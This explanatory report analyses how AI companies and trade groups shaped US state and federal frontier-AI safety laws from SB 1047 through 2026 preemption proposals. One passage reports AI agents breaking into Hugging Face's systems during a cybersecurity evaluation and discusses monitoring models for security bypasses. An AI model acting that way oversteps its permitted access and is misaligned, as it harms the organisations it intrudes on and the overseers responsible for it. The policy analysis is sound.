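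Some of the changes suited Anthropic's own position. A court that compared companies' safety protocols would tend to favour a company with a well-developed one, and Anthropic described its policy as the first in the industry. Deleting the customer checks would have spared cloud companies from carrying them out, including Google and Amazon, which had invested $6 billion in Anthropic, according to The Nation. Anthropic said it wanted the checks deleted because they duplicated federal requirements.

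Anthropic later judged SB 1047 more harshly. In August 2024, it called the bill's required protocols flexible. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

### Developers and trade groups that stayed opposed

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, sent the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies competing with China. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing the protocols. But it did not call any safety duty unworkable,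 and it already had a similar framework.

OpenAI's objection is consistent with wanting to deal with one national regulator rather than many states, but also with expecting federal rules to be weaker or to come late. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported, and by its description they would back a federal safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. It did not describe any of them as placing a duty on developers. Anthropic also thought federal rules might be best in theory, but it doubted that Congress would act in time, so it was willing to accept a state law.

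OpenAI also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. The bill would have applied to any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving its headquarters. Wiener recalled similar warnings before California passed its privacy law in 2018 and said the predicted exodus did not happen.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google faced two sets of costs because it both develops frontier models and rents out the computing clusters covered by the customer checks. Microsoft, another large cloud company, also wrote to legislators opposing the bill.

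Meta raised more specific objections in a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to a duty to meet "standards that don't exist" and to unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. The first objection resembles Anthropic's argument about immature science, and the second reflects Meta's open-weight Llama releases.

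The trade associations took a harder line than Anthropic. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which led a coalition of business groups, asked Newsom for a veto and complained of liability "regardless of culpability". That description does not fit the final text, whose central duty was to take reasonable care. A week after the August amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) had already said that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill and had called for a national approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the bill was premature and duplicated federal work. Groups that reject every possible amendment probably object to any state regulation of AI development, or to any liability.

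Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, thought liability was the real issue. He told The Markup that technology companies were not used to being held responsible for what their products do. The companies opposed duties they were already largely performing, which supports his view, though they may have sincerely preferred federal law.

The companies may also have had objections they did not state. In their long letters, Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and OpenAI's letter did not mention them. OpenAI had recently faced criticism for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements or lose their shares, terms it said it had since removed.

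Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops its own large models, supported the bill. Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, advised xAI (Fortune, 2024). Musk may have believed in the danger or wanted to slow competitors that were ahead. The bill would have imposed the same duties on xAI once its models crossed the threshold, but Musk gave up very little by publicly stating his support.

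### Start-ups and open-weight models

Supporters of the bill said it would affect almost no start-ups. But in a letter circulated by Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". They also claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The Markup traced this claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener disputed the claim, and the August amendments removed perjury from the bill.

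Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case in a letter of 2 August, before the amendments. It argued that even young companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing the many that had raised more than that from investors. But the bill counted the cost of computing for one model, not the total a company had raised.

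The firm also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many start-ups above the threshold. Cheaper computing would let more companies reach 10^26 operations, but the bill would no longer cover a run of that size once its cost fell below $100 million. The dollar condition addressed much of Ball's objection that a fixed compute threshold eventually covers small firms.

A third argument concerned "derivatives", the bill's term for copies of a covered model, including modified copies and copies combined with other software. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. Under the final text, a start-up that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning did not count as a developer. The company that trained the original model remained responsible for taking reasonable care over what others might do with it.

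SB 1047 spared start-ups the paperwork but increased the risk for companies that gave their models away. If a start-up spent $1 million adapting a future Llama model and accidentally removed its safeguards, the start-up would have had no developer's duties under the bill, but Meta might have had to show that it had anticipated such changes before release. Meta argued that developers would publish fewer models if they could be held responsible for every use. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, made the same point on behalf of small firms, many of which depend on open models that large companies release.

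In the supply-chain model of Laufer and colleagues, such start-ups would gain from safety duties on the original developer but earn nothing if that developer withdrew. Those that used free models therefore had reason to fear a withdrawal, even though the bill imposed no duties on them. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that they could also have lost a model they relied on if a court had ordered its developer to shut it down.

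The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that liability for later uses would make open releases unviable. IBM and Meta had launched the Alliance with more than 50 other organisations, so it represented large suppliers of open models as well as their users. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or share open software and models, supported the bill's goals but wanted each party's responsibility to match what it could control.

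In response to the general complaint about misuse, Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help. The company reasoned that a developer can therefore have a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This reasoning is less persuasive for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

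The final bill made some allowances for open releases. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies the developer controlled, and the developer would have been liable for harm only if its model had materially contributed to it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that the bill would not have applied to the Llama models Meta released in July 2024. But the developer of a more capable successor would have had to test what the model could do after others had changed it, and could not have published it if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable. People who expected open models to become that dangerous saw this restriction as the purpose of the bill, while those who did not expect it saw legal risk with little gain in safety.

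### The accusation that it was a barrier to entry

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that the compliance costs would burden entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech", because large companies already employ many lawyers. The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, had claimed in April that the bill gave special treatment to models built on those of the largest companies, and so would discourage newcomers from training their own.

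Both arguments have some merit. A newcomer training its first $100 million model would have had to undergo annual audits, publish a safety protocol and report incidents, with less revenue than Google to pay for this work. It could have avoided these duties by adapting an existing model for less than $10 million. But a company that can afford $100 million of computing for one model can probably afford a compliance team too. Andreessen Horowitz didn't estimate the compliance cost, so the size of the barrier is unknown.

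The large developers' response to SB 1047 counts against the claim that they wanted the bill as a barrier to competitors. If regulatory capture explained the bill, they should have been its main supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all opposed it, as did an alliance that included IBM and Meta. Anthropic came closest among large developers to supporting it in writing, but it had worked to make the bill less demanding. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill.

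The bill could have harmed competition even though large companies opposed it. A rule can hurt a large company's rivals and still cost that company more than it gains from their difficulties. Investors could therefore have been right that the bill would hurt smaller companies, even if they were wrong that large ones wanted it. Investors also had their own interest in the outcome, since a company in their portfolio might eventually have crossed the bill's threshold and many others depended on open models.

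The bill imposed the same duties on every developer above the threshold, but the developers disagreed about it. Meta would have had to answer for copies of its models that it could not recall, which helps explain its objection. Anthropic and OpenAI did not have that problem because they sold access to closed models. Both also had safety frameworks already, yet they reached opposite conclusions about the bill. They differed over whether to wait for Congress, and perhaps over how much liability they were willing to accept.

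### Newsom's veto

Newsom had been cautious from the start. At a symposium on AI in May, he said California should listen to AI pioneers who wanted regulation, but he also warned legislators against overreach and talked about keeping the state's lead.

Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether the cost and amount of computing were the right way to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

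Start-ups feared that the bill would reach too many companies, whereas Newsom said it covered too few kinds of model. A law written to meet his objection could have put duties on small developers that SB 1047 exempted. His point about specialised models has merit, but a threshold can be useful without identifying every dangerous system. SB 1047 partly used its threshold as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, since developers had to test a model above it before the bill restricted the model's release.

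The veto message does not show how much the industry's opposition influenced Newsom. His objection to the compute threshold was probably not enough on its own to cause the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.

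## State transparency and audit laws of 2025 and 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In their June 2025 report, they favoured disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They did not seriously discuss legal liability, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out.

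Wiener drew on the report for his next bill, SB 53. He also took the bill directly to the major AI companies and worked on it with the governor's office, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, did not publicly oppose it. By the following summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had backed an Illinois law that requires an annual outside audit, a requirement California had dropped.

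### What SB 53 requires and what it gave up

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a risk framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses these measures, and the state does not set a level of safety they have to reach. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change.

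The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping human control. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers.

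Legislators narrowed the bill several times to reduce opposition. The table shows the main changes listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| Provision | Earlier version | Version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
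| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Changing which developers are covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from a state department |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Some kinds of safety incident | Reportable before any harm | Reportable only after harm |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |

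For a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The other cuts made violations harder to discover. Transformer observed that without auditors, enforcement depends mostly on incident reports and whistleblowers. The legislature also removed protections for outside testers, who might have noticed a developer breaking its own rules.

SB 53 contained much of what Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, including a 15-day deadline for reporting most incidents. But it created no liability for catastrophes, so in this respect it required less of developers than Anthropic had offered.

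### Support, silence and requests for changes

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. In a letter that the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, the company said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It warned that without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also praised the exemptions for smaller companies. As with SB 1047, it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

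On 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already agreed to federal testing of its models, so it could have met California's requirements with little additional work.

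The proposal would have let developers avoid complying directly with California's law if they signed the European code or reached an agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced what the public learned because, according to Transformer, the code requires developers to write safety frameworks and model documentation but not to publish them in full. Most frontier developers had signed the code but Meta had not, so the exemption would have been less useful to Meta than to OpenAI.

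Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford to comply with. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would not normally ask for this. However, OpenAI also sought to avoid the state's requirements itself in the same letter, so exempting others would have put it at little disadvantage.

Miles Brundage, who had run policy research at OpenAI, doubted that the company was interested in harmonising regulation. He pointed out that it had never set out coherent principles for federal rules and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills, Transformer reported. SB 53 offered a narrower version of OpenAI's proposal, which allows a state agency to accept compliance with federal rules as a substitute if those rules are at least as strict as California's. The law makes no such allowance for the European code or for voluntary agreements,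 which could have been weaker.

SB 53 left out the limits on release and the liability for modified copies that had made SB 1047 a threat to Meta's open-weight models. That may explain why Meta was publicly silent on the bill, although it could also have left its objections to trade associations or raised them privately. Transformer reported hearing that industry representatives were taking most of their complaints to Wiener's office, citing paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws.

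The trade associations remained critical of SB 53 in public. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

In their joint letter, reproduced by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these three associations objected that the revenue threshold left out small developers of risky models, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The objection had independent support, since Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on company size. Removing the revenue threshold would have made smaller frontier developers publish full risk frameworks. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that large firms would want this.

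But the associations also used the letter to ask for a lighter law, including at least 60 days for companies to correct a violation, fewer reports on internal use and a clear statement that developers were not responsible for models others had substantially modified. They may have raised the small-company exemption mainly to show that the bill was badly designed. Dropping the exemption would also have made the bill more controversial, since start-ups had fought hard against SB 1047.

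### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill resembled SB 53 but had stricter deadlines and larger penalties. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the whistleblower protections covered contractors. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation of the disclosure rules and $30 million for later ones, according to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An industry-funded election campaign later targeted the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

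Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The final version cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline.

Accounts conflict on whether New York requires audits of frontier developers. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reported that the state passed an audit requirement and then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The Springfield Business Journal reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*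 (2026) both describe Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers, which supports the NYU account.

New York's changes made the law easier for developers to accept. A company that has already written a framework for California can reuse most of it in New York, so complying with the second law costs less than complying with the first. The similarity also weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. However, a developer operating in both states must still be ready to report within 72 hours, even though California usually allows 15 days.

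### Who must be audited, and by whom

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 after the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to be audited until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

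Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third-party auditor every year and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists these terms, along with a requirement that the auditor disclose conflicts of interest. State officials can see the full report, while the public gets a high-level summary.

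Illinois law requires an auditor to check whether a developer has kept the promises in its framework, but does not require the auditor to judge whether those promises are good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI auditing is still a very young profession. TechNet told legislators that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification, WTTW News reported in *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

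OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 while the legislature was still considering it. This is better evidence of their views than an endorsement after the vote, because their support could have affected the result. The annual audit is also a new obligation, unlike most of SB 53. However, both companies earn enough that the cost of an audit is unlikely to be a burden, and SB 315 lets them choose their auditors.

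California passed two related laws that September, neither of which requires frontier developers to be audited. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028, when Illinois's audit duty begins, so the first Illinois audits may take place before California has designated any.

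The final text of SB 813, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets companies pay normal market rates to the organisations that assess them, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Hiring one of these organisations is explicitly optional for developers.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to set AI safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to cover every use of AI. TechNet opposed the bill because it expected California's standards to conflict with those of other states. Legislators dropped the commission, and the Assembly passed the new version by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

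Anthropic endorsed both California bills in August, while OpenAI waited until the legislature had passed them. Lehane (2026) announced OpenAI's support in *The AI policy window is open* on 9 September, and Newsom signed the bills hours later that day, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*.

Developers may still influence what these laws require in practice. SB 813 requires the state to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups will help identify standards and develop criteria for auditors. A large developer could use them to recommend methods that work well, or methods that it already uses and its rivals would find expensive to adopt. Including competitors offers some protection against the second kind of recommendation, but only if smaller companies can spare the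 engineers.

Anthropic's own proposals now go beyond all of these laws. In 2024 the company wrote that it was not obvious which standards a testing system should use. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with a power to block their release. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes a policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay, under which an independent evaluator would publish its own view of a developer's risk report, including whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. Anthropic gives up nothing by making this proposal, but the proposal commits the company to much stronger review than the Illinois audit.

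### Audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits

The original version of SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had private organisations certify AI systems. Certification could have helped developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes this protection as a legal presumption. The arrangement resembles the exchange that Ball proposed.

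A presumption of this kind makes it harder for an injured person to win, because the court starts by assuming that a certified developer took proper care. The injured person must overcome that assumption with evidence, whereas they would otherwise have to persuade the court that the developer was careless. The protection could be valuable even if the developer still lost some cases, because it would make lawsuits less attractive and settlements cheaper.

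The enacted law does not offer this protection. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy. A developer can show the court a favourable audit, but the court can still find the developer liable. An injured person could use an audit that found serious problems. Failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

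OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813 after it lost the presumption. They also supported SB 315, although the audit terms the California committee listed include no protection from lawsuits. Their support suggests they will accept an audit without a liability shield, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to liability, because none of these laws makes developers pay victims of a catastrophe.

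The new laws could still affect future lawsuits. Transformer noted that published safety frameworks may help judges and juries decide what reasonable care means in AI development. If a developer's precautions fell well below its competitors', a plaintiff could use the competitors' frameworks against it. The disclosure laws may therefore create some of the pressure that liability would have, though a victim would still have to bring a case under existing law.

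| Law | Main duty | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Liability for harm | Supported by | Opposed or challenged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a risk framework; report incidents | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | No new liability | Anthropic | Chamber of Progress; other trade groups sought changes |
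| New York RAISE Act | Publish a risk framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | No new liability | OpenAI | Industry lobbyists sought changes |
| Illinois SB 315 | As above, plus an annual audit from 2028 | Large frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | No shield in return for an audit | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet objected to the audits |
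| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set standards for auditors; audits stay voluntary | AI auditors | An auditor can lose its designation | An audit is evidence but does not decide a case | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet; California Chamber of Commerce |

### Writing existing practice into law

Supporters of SB 53 acknowledged that developers were already doing much of what it required. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and would create a level playing field, a phrase Anthropic also used. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices, so the law would require little change from them.

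A company can gain a lot from a law that requires only what it already does. In the invented market with two equal firms, a law that makes a careless rival comply raises a careful firm's earnings from 15.5 to 40. If both firms are already careful, the law changes nothing at first but stops either from becoming careless. Anthropic made this second kind of argument when it warned that competition could weaken safety programmes.

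SB 53 provides less protection than the law in that example because it holds developers to a common standard for disclosure but not for precautions. One developer could promise to delay a dangerous model until it had strong safeguards, while another promised only to hold a meeting about the risks. Both would comply if they published their plans honestly and carried them out. The more cautious developer would still lose time to its rival, although customers and journalists could see that it was taking more precautions.

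SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking promises without requiring them to make ambitious ones. The more specific a developer's framework is, the easier it is to prove a violation, so a lawyer might advise the developer to use vague language or remove a demanding commitment. The law allows such a change as long as the company publishes it with a justification, though public criticism may discourage the company from weakening its framework.

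The strongest reason for thinking that the transparency laws change little is that, according to Transformer, SB 53 requires a handful of powerful companies to publish documents that most already shared, though inconsistently. Another report made a harsher charge in its title, *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*. Dean Ball, who had criticised SB 1047, told Transformer that mandatory disclosures about biological risks would not make the average American trust AI companies much more, but that this didn't mean the bill wasn't worth passing.

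SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, so a developer that ignores its own safety policy now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and that penalties could run into millions of dollars if an investigation proved the allegations. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The case shows that outsiders can use the law to challenge a developer, but a complaint alone does not show that the law has changed anyone's conduct.

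The weakness of SB 53's reporting rules became clearer that July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. An intrusion that injures nobody generally falls outside this category, although it may be reportable if the model also deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislature created part of this gap by limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm.

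In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including attempts to bypass another organisation's security. OpenAI also proposed that developers promptly notify affected organisations when a model got past their security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information.

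The proposal would have fixed a weakness in SB 53, but it could also have burdened OpenAI's competitors. By September, Lehane was describing expanded monitoring that OpenAI had already introduced for its newest model, Astra. Rivals without similar systems would have had to build them. If monitoring mainly requires specialised staff and software, the cost would be hardest to bear for the smallest companies the rule covered. OpenAI said federal safety requirements should apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which would limit this effect but not eliminate it.

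The request came in the final days of California's legislative session, and TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported doubts that the changes could pass in time. The article also quoted Brundage's complaint that companies could not criticise an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

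Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the September bills, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in what AI models could do. The attack on Hugging Face is another possible explanation, since it gave OpenAI an obvious reason to show that it took safety seriously. But the attack cannot explain OpenAI's support for Illinois's audits, because that support began before it.

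## The fight over overriding state AI laws

While California, New York and Illinois were writing their laws, large technology companies were asking Congress to preempt, or override, state AI rules. Congress can do this with a federal ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws, or a federal floor, which overrides only weaker ones. In 2025 the leading proposal would have banned state laws without imposing any federal duties. By mid-2026 the leading proposal was a ceiling with strict duties, and by the end of that year its Democratic sponsor was turning it into a floor.

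### What a firm can gain from a national rule

A firm may ask for federal preemption of state AI laws because it wants one set of rules nationwide, weaker rules than the states impose, or no rules at all for some years.

In an invented example, five states regulate a developer. Meeting the strictest state's safety duties costs 10 a year and also satisfies the other four. However, each government that regulates the developer also requires its own filings, which cost 1.

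| Arrangement | Safety duties | Filings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five state laws, no federal law | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Federal ceiling as strict as the strictest state | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Federal ceiling half as strict | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Ban on state laws, no federal duties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal floor, all five state laws remain | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Uniformity alone saves this developer 4. Any further savings come from doing less about safety. A developer that mainly wants uniformity should therefore accept a federal law as strict as the strictest state's. One that wants weaker duties will praise national standards in general but resist demanding ones. One that wants a delay will back a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

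A federal floor is a greater burden on the developer than having no federal law, so the developer would support one only for some other benefit, such as making careless rivals take precautions in states that have no law. That benefit may be small, because a state's law can already cover rivals based elsewhere, as SB 1047 would have done.

### A ten-year ban with nothing in its place

In March 2025, as the White House collected advice for a national AI plan, Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed that developers work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing information about risks and testing models at federal sites. Participating companies would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. OpenAI offered no binding duty in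 exchange, so the request looks more like a wish for light duties or none than for uniform ones.

Google asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development, TechTarget reported. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Amazon complained about the patchwork without explicitly asking for preemption, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic mentioned preemption in its submission.

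Republicans in Congress then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz had suggested the idea at a hearing in May, where Altman told him that complying with differing state rules would be difficult, PBS reported. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, so Microsoft's silence in March did not mean it was indifferent. A lobbying group that Meta had funded also paid for advertisements supporting the moratorium.

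State officials from both parties objected to the moratorium. Forty-four attorneys general warned that it would stop states from dealing with deepfake scams and discriminatory algorithms, Mondaq reported. Senators narrowed the moratorium to states that sought money from a new $500 million federal fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for people's images and likenesses.

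She abandoned that deal within a day. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted her explanation that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". If she was right, a ban on state laws would leave nobody regulating AI, even if its supporters sincerely promised a federal law later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium (Perrigo and Chow, 2025). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

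Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September instead of waiting for the federal law it preferred, which is more consistent with wanting uniform rules than with wanting none.

### Pressure on the states from the White House and the courts

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld certain federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the technology industry welcomed the order, while attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal preemption.

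An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preempting state laws would require an act of Congress. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made the same argument against the order. The federal government can still make a law expensive for a state to keep, or discourage legislators from passing one.

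Utah's HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, much as in California. Large developers with popular chatbots that minors could foreseeably use would also have needed child protection plans, and whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue.

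In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The administration took a harder line than some developers, since Anthropic had endorsed similar duties in California. Republican voters did not seem to hold the bill against its sponsor, Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

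Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI each sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

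The lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to accept a lighter law, though the order of events doesn't prove that they caused the rewrite. xAI got that lighter law without having to win its case. Musk had supported SB 1047, but that bill concerned catastrophes, so a company could consistently support it and oppose Colorado's rules on everyday decisions.

The Federal Trade Commission tried another way to override state laws that July. It sought comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would take precedence over a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

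In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), praised the proposal's urgency and warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenges. His response suggests that the CCIA wanted rules that were light as well as uniform.

### Federal duties in exchange for a ceiling

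On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let states regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that this would have cancelled a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another California law on watermarking. Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while still letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

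In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have taken on stricter duties than any state imposed. Illinois requires an audit once a year, but the draft required one every six months, by licensed auditors with full access to a company's records, staff and systems. Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The audit and transparency duties would have expired along with the preemption after three years unless Congress renewed them.

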